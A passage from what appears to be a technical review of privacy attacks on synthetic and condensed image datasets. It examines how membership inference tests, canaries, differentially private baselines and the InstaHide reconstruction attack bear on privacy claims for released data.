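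The corrected baseline is obviously not private, since releasing it would publish 500 people's photographs. The attack on it came close to the ceiling, so it must have recognised most of the 500, yet its success rate was only 50.8 percent. A success rate of 50.5 percent is therefore not proof that condensed images are private.

This doesn't show that condensation is as bad for privacy as publishing photographs, and the LiRA results suggest that it is better. At a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, an attacker who recognises 500 published photographs with almost no false alarms does far better than chance, while the LiRA curves for condensed images stayed close to chance. Carlini and colleagues compare the two methods only by attack advantage, and the LiRA results at low false positive rates seem to be the best remaining evidence for Dong and colleagues' privacy claim.

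Another comparison in the original paper weakens its privacy claim. Dong and colleagues trained classifiers on images from an ordinary generator with no privacy protection, and the loss-threshold attack on those classifiers also had an advantage of about zero. When they attacked the CelebA generator itself, the AUC was 0.56, so the attack on the classifiers had missed a leak in the generator. Apart from the visual comparison, they did not test the condensed images directly.

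### Accuracy and differentially private training

The condensation paper's title describes privacy as "for free", but Carlini and colleagues object that the method greatly reduces accuracy. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images condensed by distribution matching were 59 percent accurate, while the best classifiers trained on all the real images exceed 96 percent. Carlini and colleagues also compared condensation with differentially private training, which limits how much each image can change the weights and adds noise to every update.

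| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on new images | Epsilon | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 59% | no guarantee | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
| Private training, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| Private training, same network, with far less protection | 77% | over 5,000 | 3.0 ± 1.0% |
| Private training, published in 2020 | 64% | 2 | below 0.8% |
| Private training, published in 2022 | 66% | 2 | below 0.8% |

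They conclude that distribution matching is not better on any measure. The last two rows support this well, since those classifiers are more accurate, have a lower measured advantage and come with a proof. The rows for the same network support it less clearly, because the measured advantage is higher than for condensation and the conclusion relies on the margins of error.

The comparison is also less relevant to an organisation that wants to release a dataset, because private training produces one finished classifier, while a condensed dataset lets outsiders train their own. For that purpose, condensation should be compared with private generators. Dong and colleagues did this and found condensation clearly more accurate, but the generators had a proven epsilon and condensation had only an estimated one.

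### How Dong and colleagues estimated epsilon

If a procedure is differentially private with parameter epsilon and negligible delta, no attack can have a true positive rate (TPR) more than e^ε times its false positive rate (FPR). A measured ratio therefore implies that epsilon is at least ln(TPR/FPR). Dong and colleagues used the ratio from their LiRA results on FashionMNIST to report an "empirical" epsilon of 2.30 for distribution matching, which corresponds to a ratio of about ten, and compared it with the generators' guaranteed epsilons of 2 and 10.

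Carlini and colleagues object that a lower bound does not guarantee privacy, since a better attack might find a much higher ratio of true positives to false positives. The estimate is also unreliable as a lower bound because it comes from a single point on the curve with no confidence interval, so a ratio of ten could come from ten correctly identified members and one false alarm.

Dong and colleagues had written that their empirical epsilon is not the real epsilon. They defended the comparison by treating attacks that query the classifier as the only threat, although the attacker they first described also has the synthetic images.

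An average over all images can also hide people who have no protection. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can identify every member of some recognisable tenth of the dataset, with no false alarms, and tosses a coin for everyone else. The attack has a true positive rate of 55 percent and a false positive rate of 45 percent. The ratio of the two is 1.22, which corresponds to an epsilon of only 0.2.

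### Two aeroplanes

Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, so Carlini and colleagues built one on which condensation should do badly. They removed all but one of the aeroplane images (class zero) from CIFAR-10, then made a second version that kept two aeroplanes but was otherwise identical. They ran distribution matching on both versions, starting from noise and producing the same number of condensed images for each, and trained many classifiers on the results. An attacker who queried a classifier with the second aeroplane could tell every time which version had been used to train it.

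If the data contains only one aeroplane, all the synthetic aeroplanes have to match the features of that picture. If a second is added, they have to match the average of the two pictures' features instead, and the classifier learns to detect the difference. A differentially private method with a small epsilon would have to produce almost the same output with or without the second picture.

The experiment rules out any useful differential privacy guarantee for distribution matching. It does not contradict the m/n bound, which assumes far fewer synthetic images than private ones in each class. Here there were only one or two private images, so the bound gives no guarantee. The result is also compatible with the average attack advantage on ordinary CIFAR-10, which has 2,500 members per class. But hospital datasets do include classes with two patients, and condensing scans of a rare disease into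 50 synthetic ones would come close to the case Carlini and colleagues constructed.

### The assumption behind the proof

Carlini and colleagues also think the theory proves very little. In the linear case, distribution matching only shifts the starting images so that their average matches the private average. Real photographs hardly change because their average is already close to it, while noise images remain noise around a new centre. Carlini and colleagues say this cannot noticeably improve a classifier, so nobody would use the method the theorem describes.

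This claim seems slightly too strong. The real method moves each class separately, so the noise for "horse" and the noise for "ship" end up around different averages, and a classifier can learn from that difference. Dong and colleagues report about 27 percent accuracy for linear condensation on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent. But the linear proof does not account for the gap between 27 percent and 59 percent.

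The more damaging objection is to the assumption that training picks weights with probability proportional to exp(−total loss). This is the exponential mechanism, a standard way to achieve differential privacy, and its epsilon is twice the range of the loss. Training this way would give a privacy guarantee even without condensation, including for a classifier trained directly on the private photographs. Much of the guarantee in the proof therefore comes from the assumed training procedure. Earlier researchers had used the same assumption to design attacks, and Carlini and colleagues consider that use harmless because nobody's privacy depended on it.

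The bound also covers only the classifier, but the organisation releases the images. In the linear case, the average of the synthetic images equals the average of the private ones. An attacker who knows every private image except one can multiply the average by the number of private images, subtract the known images and recover the missing one. Few real attackers know that much, but differential privacy has to protect against those who do.

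### Near-chance results on handwritten digits

*Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba, 2022) also reports that attacks fail on condensed data. The researchers condensed 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST into 500 images, using distribution matching, gradient matching and a new method of their own. They trained classifiers on the condensed images and ran five standard attacks, one with a simple threshold and four with trained attack classifiers. The attacks had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 against a classifier trained on the 10,000 real digits, and 0.50 to 0.54 against those trained on condensed digits. Zhou and colleagues concluded that condensed data contain little information about which images were in the original dataset.

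Their table also includes a classifier trained on 500 real digits picked at random, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55. Carlini and colleagues had to correct this baseline, but here it has the right members and non-members from the start. The attacks again show no difference between condensing the images and publishing a random 5 percent of them. Classifiers trained on the condensed images were more accurate, at 98.3 to 98.5 percent against 96.8 percent for the random digits.

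An attacker who recognised all 500 published digits and knew nothing about the other 9,500 members would have an AUC of 0.525. Three of the five attacks scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on this baseline, so they were probably detecting something other than membership. The members came from MNIST's training set and the non-members from its test set, and a slight difference between the two sets would be enough to explain these scores. The 0.54 for condensed digits may have the same cause.

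### Trajectory matching and the Information Revelation Attack

Newer condensation methods use much more information from the private images. In trajectory matching, the organisation trains an "expert" network on T and saves its weights along the way. It then adjusts the synthetic images until a network that starts from one set of saved weights and trains on those images for a few steps ends up close to a later set, relative to how far the expert moved between the two. Distribution matching compares images using random networks that were not trained on T. An expert network was trained on T and may have memorised some of it, so the synthetic images might pass on what it memorised.

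Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, tested five such methods with what they call the Information Revelation Attack. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who ran the image compression experiments.) The attacker has only the released images and some similar public data, and proceeds in stages:

1. Train a classifier on the release and record how its loss falls. A second model, trained on 8,000 such loss curves, guesses which condensation method and which network design the organisation used. It was right about 80 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, with 20 combinations to choose from.
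2. Train a local classifier on the release. Feed it images labelled as members and non-members, collect the outputs of every layer, and train an attack classifier on them.
3. Train an image generator, with the local classifier as a guide, to reconstruct private images.

SelMatch, one of the five methods, produced 1,000 synthetic images per class from CIFAR-10 using a ResNet18 network. The attack had a balanced accuracy of 94 percent and found 74.8 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Online LiRA found 8.4 percent of members at that rate when it attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained directly on the private images. Chen and colleagues call their results surprisingly high and attribute them to the attacker's full access to the local classifier.

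An experiment with 100 SelMatch images per class seems to support this. When the attack used the outputs of every layer, it found 53.1 percent of members at a 0.1 percent false positive rate. When it used only the final output, it found 3.3 percent, and its balanced accuracy fell from 88 to 67 percent. (Chen and colleagues say this was with ResNet18, but their main results give 45.7 percent for that network, and 53.1 percent appears to belong to a different one.)

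#### What the attack was trained to recognise

The way Chen and colleagues divided the images casts doubt on all of these numbers. They split the CIFAR-10 training set at random and used 80 percent for condensation. They put the other 20 percent, or 10,000 images, in the attacker's auxiliary data as "member" samples. Those images were not used to compute the release, so by any normal definition they are non-members. For CIFAR-10, the auxiliary data also included CINIC-10, another image dataset with the same ten classes. Chen and colleagues do not say which images served as non-members, but CINIC-10 is the most likely source.

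If that description of the split is accurate, the attack classifier cannot have learned to recognise membership, because neither its "members" nor its non-members influenced the release. The two groups differed only in their source. The classifier could have learned to tell CIFAR-10 images from CINIC-10 images, and if the test images came from the same two sources, it would then score highly regardless of what the release leaked.

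The two collections do differ. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) describe building CINIC-10 from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and 210,000 pictures from ImageNet, a much larger database, which they shrank to the size of CIFAR-10's images. They describe the ImageNet pictures as noisier than CIFAR-10's and less consistently cropped and centred, and they found cows and goats in the deer class. They present the difference as an advantage because it lets researchers test how well a model trained on one source performs on another.

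CINIC-10 includes CIFAR-10, which makes up two ninths of its images. If the non-members were a random sample of CINIC-10, an attack that only recognised which dataset an image came from would wrongly call two ninths of them members, so its balanced accuracy could not exceed 89 percent. The reported figure is 94 percent, so this explanation holds only if Chen and colleagues first removed the CIFAR-10 images from CINIC-10. They could have done so easily, because Darlow and colleagues put each image's origin in its file name, and anyone looking for non-members would have a good reason to remove them.

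Two other patterns are better explained by a difference between datasets than by membership. First, attacks usually work better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because each class has fewer images, but with 100 SelMatch images per class and the same network, this attack found 45.7 percent of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.5 percent on CIFAR-100. Second, the large gain from the hidden layers is what one would expect if the attack were detecting which dataset an image came from. These layers respond to texture, sharpness and framing, which differ between datasets, whereas the classifier's final output mostly reflects the class. But hidden layers may also carry some membership information, so the gain isn't conclusive.

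Chen and colleagues already had the images for a proper test. Their 20 percent is a random sample from the same source as the 80 percent, so it would make an ideal set of non-members, with the condensed images' real sources as members. Training the attack would then require shadow releases, which take a lot of computation to produce with trajectory matching. A blind classifier would be an easier first check. If it did nearly as well as the attack, the 94 percent would be weak evidence that the release leaks membership.

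The reconstruction stage has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues count a generated picture as a recovered member if a classifier trained on the real data puts it in the intended class, and 94 to 95 percent of the pictures met this test for the best releases. But any convincing new picture of a frog would also pass as a recovered frog, so the test measures whether the generator can produce recognizable pictures of each class. They also measured how close each generated picture was to the nearest real one in the classifier's features, which is more relevant, but they don't compare this with the distance between two unrelated real pictures.

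Trajectory matching is still not safe. SelMatch starts from selected real images and updates only some of them, and Dong and colleagues had found that starting from real photographs reveals those photographs. At 1,000 images per class, a release starts from 10,000 of the original dataset's 40,000 images. An attacker who recognised all 10,000 would have a success rate of 62.5 percent without learning anything from the expert networks. Someone who holds the release could look for these images by comparing each candidate photograph with the released pictures.

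## Generated images: average risk and the most exposed images

A generator fine-tuned on private photographs has trained on them directly, like the expert networks in trajectory matching, so the images it generates can reveal what it memorised. Two research groups have run LiRA against classifiers trained only on generated images. Resmini and colleagues found moderate average leakage across ordinary photographs. Aerni and colleagues also measured leakage for the most exposed images, and found that a method that looked safe on average protected those images very badly.

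### More generated images, more leakage

Resmini and colleagues use a captioning model to describe every private photograph, for example as "a castle on a hill with trees and bushes". They fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.0 on the photographs and captions, then use the same captions to generate new pictures. A "teacher" classifier, trained on the real photographs, gives each new picture a probability for every class. A "student" classifier, the target of the attack, learns only from the new pictures and those probabilities. The same caption gives a different picture with each random seed, so the synthetic dataset can be any size. The researchers tried sizes from 0.1 to 20 times the original and attacked each student using 256 shadow models.

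On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC stayed between 0.515 and 0.530 at every synthetic dataset size. On StanfordCars, which has 196 car models and about 42 training photographs of each, the AUC rose from 0.550 at the smallest size to 0.794 at the largest, while the student classifier's accuracy rose from 30 to 88 percent. The smallest synthetic dataset had about four pictures per car model, so the AUC at that size was probably low because the classifier had learned very little. Across all ten datasets, the largest average increase in AUC, 0.043, came when the synthetic dataset grew from 1 to 5 times the original size. Growing it from 10 to 20 times added only 0.007.

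The next table compares the most accurate student with its teacher on five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Real training images per class | AUC against the teacher | AUC against the student | Accuracy, teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.539 | 0.528 | 97.5%, 97.3% |
| Food101 | 750 | 0.656 | 0.589 | 86.8%, 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 0.703 | 0.628 | 85.5%, 85.7% |
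| StanfordCars | 42 | 0.825 | 0.794 | 88.2%, 88.0% |
| Caltech101 | 30 | 0.678 | 0.606 | 92.3%, 92.6% |

The students lost almost no accuracy, but the attack's average AUC over the ten datasets fell only from 0.668 to 0.613, so the attack kept about two thirds of its margin over chance. The near-chance result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about the generated images, because the teacher, which trained on the real photographs, scored only 0.539. Both classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, which alone reduces leakage.

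Some of the leak probably comes through the labels. In a side experiment on photographs of cat and dog breeds, students trained on generated pictures were about 3 percent accurate with plain class labels and about 80 percent accurate with the teacher's probabilities as labels. The probabilities carry a lot of what the teacher learned, and a larger synthetic dataset gives the student more of the teacher's answers to copy. An organisation that releases generated pictures with these probabilities also releases all of those answers.

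### Shadow models that skip the generator

These AUCs are open to doubt because of how the shadow models seem to have been trained. Resmini and colleagues write that they split each real test set and trained the shadow models on half of it, and they mention no generator or teacher at this stage. If the description is complete, the shadow models for CIFAR-10 learned from only 5,000 real photographs, while the largest student dataset had a million generated images. It is also unclear where the attack would get "in" scores for a private training photograph, since no shadow model was trained on one.

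Mismatched shadow models usually push an attack's performance towards chance. The mismatch is worse for the student than for the teacher, because the teacher trained on real photographs. Part of the 0.055 difference in AUC between teachers and students may therefore come from the attack rather than the generator.

*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to attack a student model. "Transfer" LiRA trains shadow teachers and uses them directly to attack the student. "End-to-end" LiRA repeats the whole procedure, so each shadow teacher labels the student's images and a shadow student trains on the result. The end-to-end version requires the attacker to know which images the student trained on, and a released dataset provides them.

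Their CIFAR-10 teacher trained on 30,000 private photographs, and the student trained only on 14,725 different ones that the teacher had labelled. For many of the private images, the end-to-end attack still did nearly as well against the student as LiRA did against the teacher. A theorem guarantees that the student cannot leak more about the teacher's data than the teacher does, but not that it leaks much less.

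Jagielski and colleagues could tell whether a private photograph of a red parrot was in the teacher's training set 73 percent of the time, using the teacher's predictions on ten other images. Two of these showed birds, and the other eight had similar red colours. A teacher that had trained on the parrot gave those eight a slightly higher probability of being birds. The same leak can occur when a teacher labels generated images, although the students in this study learned from real photographs.

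### A defence that exposes one person

Resmini and colleagues report neither a true positive rate at a low false positive rate nor any result for individual images, so a few photographs could be much more exposed than their averages suggest. Aerni and colleagues give an extreme example, an absurd defence they call "name and shame", which reports only whether one particular person was in the dataset. With 50,000 candidate images, the best attack on this defence has a success rate of at most 50.001 percent, and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate barely reflects the leak either.

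Aerni and colleagues therefore measure the attack on one image at a time. They repeat the training many times, including the image in about half the runs. The image's true positive rate is the share of runs with the image in which the attack flags it, and its false positive rate is the share of runs without the image in which the attack flags it. For the target of name and shame, these rates are 100 percent and zero.

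They then tried this on ordinary classifiers, using 20,000 models that had each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used 64 as shadow models and attacked the other 19,936. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA's true positive rate was 4 percent averaged over all the images, 63 percent for the 500 most exposed images taken together, and 99.9 percent for the single most exposed image.

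### Why mislabelled and unusual images stand out

Many of the most exposed CIFAR-10 images have a wrong label, such as a picture of people labelled "truck". Others are ambiguous or odd, including a bird on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. A classifier can predict the label of an ordinary ship from thousands of other ships, so leaving that picture out of training changes almost nothing. It can predict "truck" for the picture of people only by memorising that picture.

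In an invented example, a photograph of a deer is mislabeled "ship". A classifier that trained on it gives "ship" a probability of 0.9, and one that didn't gives 0.001. On LiRA's logit scale, these are 2.2 and −6.9. The gap of about 9 is far larger than the usual variation between models, so one query is enough to tell whether a classifier trained on the photograph. For the easy ship on open water in the earlier example, the average logits with and without training on the image were only 0.2 apart.

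*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* examined which pixels a CIFAR-10 classifier relied on. For typical images, the classifier used the object itself. For the most exposed images, it mostly used incidental details, such as a red net in front of a cat or the people riding on a truck.

Aerni and colleagues cite a proof by Vitaly Feldman that a classifier has to memorise some labels to be as accurate as possible when the data include many rare cases. High accuracy may therefore require some exposure of unusual images. Hospital data contain many rare cases, and those patients may have more they want to keep private than most.

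### Canaries and how to choose them

Few organisations can train 20,000 models, let alone compute 20,000 releases. Aerni and colleagues instead add to the original dataset canaries, which are images designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural image. They still use 64 models and 500 images, each included or left out by coin toss, but all 500 are now canaries.

Choosing the 500 images at random would give a true positive rate of about 4 percent, the same as for the whole dataset, and even the 500 most exposed natural images reach only 63 percent. But when Aerni and colleagues gave random CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels, the results came close to those for the single most exposed image.

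Canaries should also not make one another easier to learn. If a tester planted 500 pictures of boats on land, the classifier would learn that boats can be on land, and no single picture would stand out. Random wrong labels avoid this because they have no pattern to learn. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) also reports that adding one canary can make a model less sensitive to another, and that designing canaries to interfere less gave higher leakage estimates.

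The right canary depends on the method being tested. Self-supervised learning, for example, trains most of the network without labels, so a wrong label has little effect. Aerni and colleagues found that two classifiers trained this way gave the planted wrong label only 1.3 percent of the time, so they used 500 downsized ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, as canaries instead.

Mislabelled canaries alone understate the leakage from SELENA, another defence. SELENA trains 25 teachers on overlapping parts of the data, and for each image the student copies only teachers that did not train on that image. This provably leaks nothing if the attacker asks the teachers only about the image itself. But if the dataset contains a near copy of a mislabelled image, some of the teachers that label the near copy will have trained on the mislabelled image, and they pass its wrong label to the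 student. The attack's true positive rate was 13.8 percent with mislabelled canaries alone, and 52.7 percent when each canary had a duplicate that was in the data half the time.

### Five defences on average and at their worst

Aerni and colleagues tuned each defence to reach at least 88 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The self-supervised defence appears twice in the table because they tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo. The last two columns show the share of members that the attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

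| Method | Accuracy | Canaries | Random images, standard LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP (randomises confidence scores) | 88.3% | Wrong labels | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (keeps the training loss from falling too low) | 88.9% | Wrong labels | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | Wrong labels with duplicates | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | ImageNet photographs | 5.8% | 40.6% |
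| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | ImageNet photographs | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | Wrong labels | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | Wrong labels | 13.4% | 100.0% |

Data-free distillation is the closest of these to releasing a generated dataset. It works like this:

1. Train a teacher on the private photographs.
2. Train a generator to produce images whose statistics inside the teacher match those that the teacher stored during training.
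3. Train a student on the generated images, with the teacher's probabilities as labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Aerni and colleagues ran 240 rounds with 256 new images in each, about 61,000 in all.

The generated images look like noise compared with the private ones, and earlier researchers had compared the two sets by eye to argue that such methods protect privacy. Data-free distillation had the lowest leakage of any defence in the table on random images, but the second highest on canaries. At the cut-off for a 0.1 percent false positive rate, the attack's success rate against it would be 50.6 percent on random images and 86 percent on canaries.

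No student trained on a canary or its wrong label. Aerni and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but the parrot example suggests one. A teacher that has memorised a deer as a "ship" is probably slightly biased towards "ship" on generated images with similar features, and the student learns that bias. Aerni and colleagues detected the leak with standard LiRA, using shadow students trained with the full procedure, and failed to build a stronger attack.

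Adapting the attack made a large difference for two of the other defences. The self-supervised networks learn to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, so Aerni and colleagues measured that similarity, averaged over six pairs, instead of the classifier's confidence. For MoCo, this raised the share of members found on random images from 2.0 to 23.6 percent when the attacker could query the inner network. The share was 3.6 percent when the attacker had access only to the final classifier. Against HAMP, the attack that uses only labels found over ten percentage points more of the canaries than LiRA did.

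### Noisy training as a baseline

The designers of these defences usually compared them with differentially private training and concluded that it reduced accuracy too much. Aerni and colleagues found that none of the five original evaluations used a private baseline with more than 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They properly tuned a baseline using DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for such training. They added so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless (epsilon in the thousands or far higher), and treated DP-SGD as another defence without a proof.

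| DP-SGD version | Accuracy | Random images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| High accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

At 88 percent accuracy, the attack found about ten times as many canaries under HAMP, the next-best defence on this measure, as under DP-SGD. This is probably largely because DP-SGD limits each image's effect on the weights, and a mislabelled image would otherwise have an unusually large effect. But the advantage disappears near 92 percent accuracy. SELENA was more accurate and leaked less than the last DP-SGD version, while data-free distillation was slightly more accurate and leaked only somewhat more. Neither that DP-SGD version, SELENA nor data-free distillation would be acceptable for sensitive photographs.

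DP-SGD as they used it produces a classifier, so an organisation that wants to release images can't simply switch to it. The organisation could use DP-SGD to train the teacher and the generator. Jagielski and colleagues expect that a teacher that leaks less would produce a student that leaks less, because the images most exposed in their teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student.

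### Uneven risk in other record-level studies

Most newer work on individual records uses tables, where generating data and training models takes little compute. Tapre (2026), in *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*, planted a leak in a table of bank customers that exposed every record in a class making up 3 percent of the data. The attack recovered all 741 records, yet the release passed a test that allowed a 5 percent leak.

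Testing each group separately catches this, but small groups have too few records. At a 1 percent false positive rate and the same tolerance, a group needs 49 members for a leak at the limit to produce one hit on average, and 152 for a harmless release to pass reliably. Tapre, who sells a product that checks synthetic tables, reports that three versions of a group-by-group test all rejected clean data. Ordinary table generators showed no leak above the tolerance, in the rare class or overall, so uneven exposure is not inevitable.

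Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, studied tables and images and found a problem with the coin-toss protocol. It draws a new random dataset for every run, so it measures a record's average risk over all the datasets it might have been in, but an organisation releases only one. A picture of a boat on land is unusual in a dataset with no others, and much less unusual in a dataset with twenty such pictures. Their alternative keeps the real dataset fixed, swaps the record being tested for another, and retrains with new random starting weights.

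They called a record high-risk if the attack's AUC on it exceeded 0.8. The usual protocol missed 94 percent of the high-risk records for a table of census records and the Synthpop generator, and 40 percent for a classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that the larger dataset helps because an unusual image is more likely to remain unusual in another large sample. The design with 500 canaries and 49,500 fixed images avoids much of the problem. Repeating a release for every image is impractical, but a tester could do it for a few that look likely to be exposed.

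Finding the most exposed images now takes less computation. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, a study of image classifiers that Pollock, Shilov and colleagues presented in 2025, identifies them without shadow models. It uses records that training already produces, such as how the loss on each image changes. This requires a model that trains on the private images, so it suits methods with a teacher but not distribution matching, which has none. A single run of an attack is a less reliable way to find these images. Jebreel and Sánchez cite a comparison of six attacks in which the lists of images flagged in two runs overlapped by less than 40 percent at a 0.1 percent false positive rate.

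Under differential privacy, unusual records can still be the easiest to attack, because epsilon limits the privacy loss of the worst-placed record and typical records usually lose much less. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a small part of the privacy budget to estimate how unusual each record is, then gives the unusual ones less weight in the generator. In the simplest version, halving a record's weight halves the bound on its privacy loss from training the generator. The method clearly made attacks on outliers less successful in simulated tables, but the gains on three real tables varied. Nobody seems to have tried it on images, and a generator that gives rare patients less weight will also represent them less well.

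### Are canaries too artificial?

A defender can object that real data contain nothing like 500 deliberately mislabelled pictures. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), which reuses the setup with 500 canaries and 64 models, says that it flips the labels to maximise leakage. The setup also helps the attacker because LiRA scores the probability of the wrong label, which someone with only the photograph would not know. They could try all ten labels, but this could produce up to ten times as many false alarms.

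The results from the 20,000 classifiers partly answer the objection, because the image with a true positive rate of 99.9 percent was an ordinary member of CIFAR-10, not a planted one. Wrong labels are common in real collections, and a hospital's diagnoses will include some. But those classifiers trained directly on the photographs, so the results do not show whether natural images in a released dataset stay exposed when a teacher and a generator separate them from the target classifier.

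Jagielski and colleagues' experiment is the closest test, since they planted nothing and measured every image over more than 1,000 models. Distillation lowered the average attack accuracy and protected some images well, but for 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 images the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 points. That figure alone overstates the problem, because accuracy cannot fall far for an image that was already hard to attack. The stronger evidence is that the images most exposed before distillation tended to remain the most exposed afterwards. The student models trained on real photographs, which may pass on more membership information than generated images.

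For data-free distillation, the 1.3 percent for random images is an average over 16,000 guesses about members, because each of the 500 images was a member in 32 runs. The attack got about 208 of these guesses right at the 0.1 percent cut-off, while an attack with no information would get about 16. The 208 could be spread over hundreds of images, or six or seven images caught in every run could account for nearly all of them. The average doesn't distinguish the two cases, but the tester can do so by counting the hits for each image in the existing data.

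The 72.2 percent estimates what could happen to someone whose picture the teacher had to memorise, not how many ordinary people a release exposes. How realistic that estimate is depends on the canary. Aerni and colleagues found near copies with different labels in CIFAR-10, including a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembles another bird, although SELENA's designers had thought such cases unlikely. They also tested a harsher version in which every canary had an equally mislabelled duplicate that was always in the data. The attack then found 99.7 percent of the canaries, but Aerni and colleagues found no such pair in CIFAR-10 and describe the setting as not entirely realistic.

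A tester can weaken the objection by also planting unusual images with correct labels. For a hospital, these might be scans with implants or rare findings, each different from the others. Such images matter more for testing a method like that of Resmini and colleagues than for testing data-free distillation, because an unusual photograph gets an unusual caption, and at 20 times the original size the generator makes twenty pictures from it. Mislabelled canaries mainly test for leakage through the teacher's labels. Adding correctly labelled unusual images would also test for leakage through the generated pictures.

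## Testing the released images directly

Most of the attacks so far query a classifier f trained on the released images S. Testing S directly can reveal leaks that such an attack misses, but a badly chosen direct test can also miss leaks that the attack on f finds.

### The success rate on f is a floor

Suppose an attack on f is right 58 percent of the time. Anyone who holds S can train a classifier on it with the same recipe, run the same attack and also be right 58 percent of the time. The best attack on S is therefore at least as strong as the best attack on f. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let b be 1 if an image x was in T and 0 if it was not. Whoever trains f uses S, some fresh randomness and nothing else that depends on b, so

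I(b; f) ≤ I(b; S)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The same inequality holds for the advantage of the best possible attacker.

A 50 percent attack success rate on a classifier f trained on the released images S does not limit how much S itself may leak. Unlike someone who can only query one f, a holder of S can train a hundred classifiers on it and average their scores, which removes much of the randomness of training.

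Suppose an organisation releases 9,999 pictures from a generator that never saw the private data, along with one unchanged photograph from T. The photograph is the easy ship on open water, whose average logits with and without training on it were 0.2 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The best possible attack on f is right about this photograph 54 percent of the time. Someone with S and a copy of the photograph can find it among the 10,000 images and be certain it was in T. Even this perfect direct attack has an average success rate of only 50.002 percent over an original dataset of 25,000 images.

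In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) condensed CIFAR-10 with 500 mislabelled canaries, trained classifiers on the condensed data and attacked the classifiers with LiRA, using 32 shadow models.

| Condensation method | Starting images | Accuracy | Canaries found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private photographs | 84.3% | 18.0% |
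| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching | Images from another source | 75.0% | 0.18% |
| Gradient matching | Private photographs | 84.4% | 17.7% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Private photographs | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Images from another source | 80.4% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching (DATM) | Private photographs | 84.5% | 1.3% |

They report that for some condensation methods the attack on the classifier nearly failed, although the released images looked almost exactly like the private ones. This was clearest for the two trajectory-matching methods that started from private photographs. Zhao and Zhang argue that this is not meaningful privacy protection, which seems right, since anyone can look at the released images and see nearly what the private ones show.

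They also tested releases of 20,000 original images. A random selection included about 40 percent of the mislabelled canaries, while a method that favors images the network repeatedly forgets during training included 74 percent. Anyone who has the release can find every canary in it by lookup, with no false alarms, regardless of what the attack on the classifier finds.

If S is public, it is a weak defence to say that attackers will see only a classifier and won't know which data it came from. *Have I Seen You?* (2026), a study of synthetic face datasets, reports an attack on eleven face recognition models that identified the synthetic training dataset every time and the real dataset behind the generator in 54.5 percent of cases.

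### InstaHide

Direct attacks have done the most damage to encodings. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a light encryption that would let hospitals and others pool images for training. It encodes a private image as follows:

1. Pick k − 1 other images at random, usually one more private image and the rest from a large public collection.
2. Blend all k images with random weights that add up to 1, and blend the labels of the private ones in the same way.
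3. Flip the sign of each pixel at random. (The pixel values are centred on zero, so this changes the colours.)

The owner encodes every private image again for each pass through the data, typically 50 or 100 times, making new random choices each time. The encoded pictures look like coloured static, and a classifier trained on them loses little accuracy. The designers argued that an attacker would have to solve a difficult computational problem, though they did not aim for the strength of standard encryption.

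Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke the scheme using only the encoded images. They began by dropping all the random signs, which hide very little. If a blended pixel has the value −0.3, the encoding contains either 0.3 or −0.3, so the attacker still learns that its absolute value is 0.3.

The rest of the attack works because two encodings of the same private image are slightly more alike than two unrelated ones. Carlini and colleagues made their own encodings and trained a neural network to judge whether a pair shares a source image, with 91 percent accuracy. This is already a privacy leak, because someone with a candidate photograph could carry out a membership inference attack by encoding it and comparing the result with the released encodings.

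The attackers then grouped the encodings by source image. In the designers' public challenge, 5,000 encodings came from 100 private images with k = 6. Every encoding contained two private images, so each private image appeared in about 100 encodings, blended with different images each time. The attackers searched for the 100 originals that best fit all the encodings at once, and rebuilt nearly identical copies of all 100 in under an hour. They could check the copies because a separate flaw in the random number generator revealed the true images.

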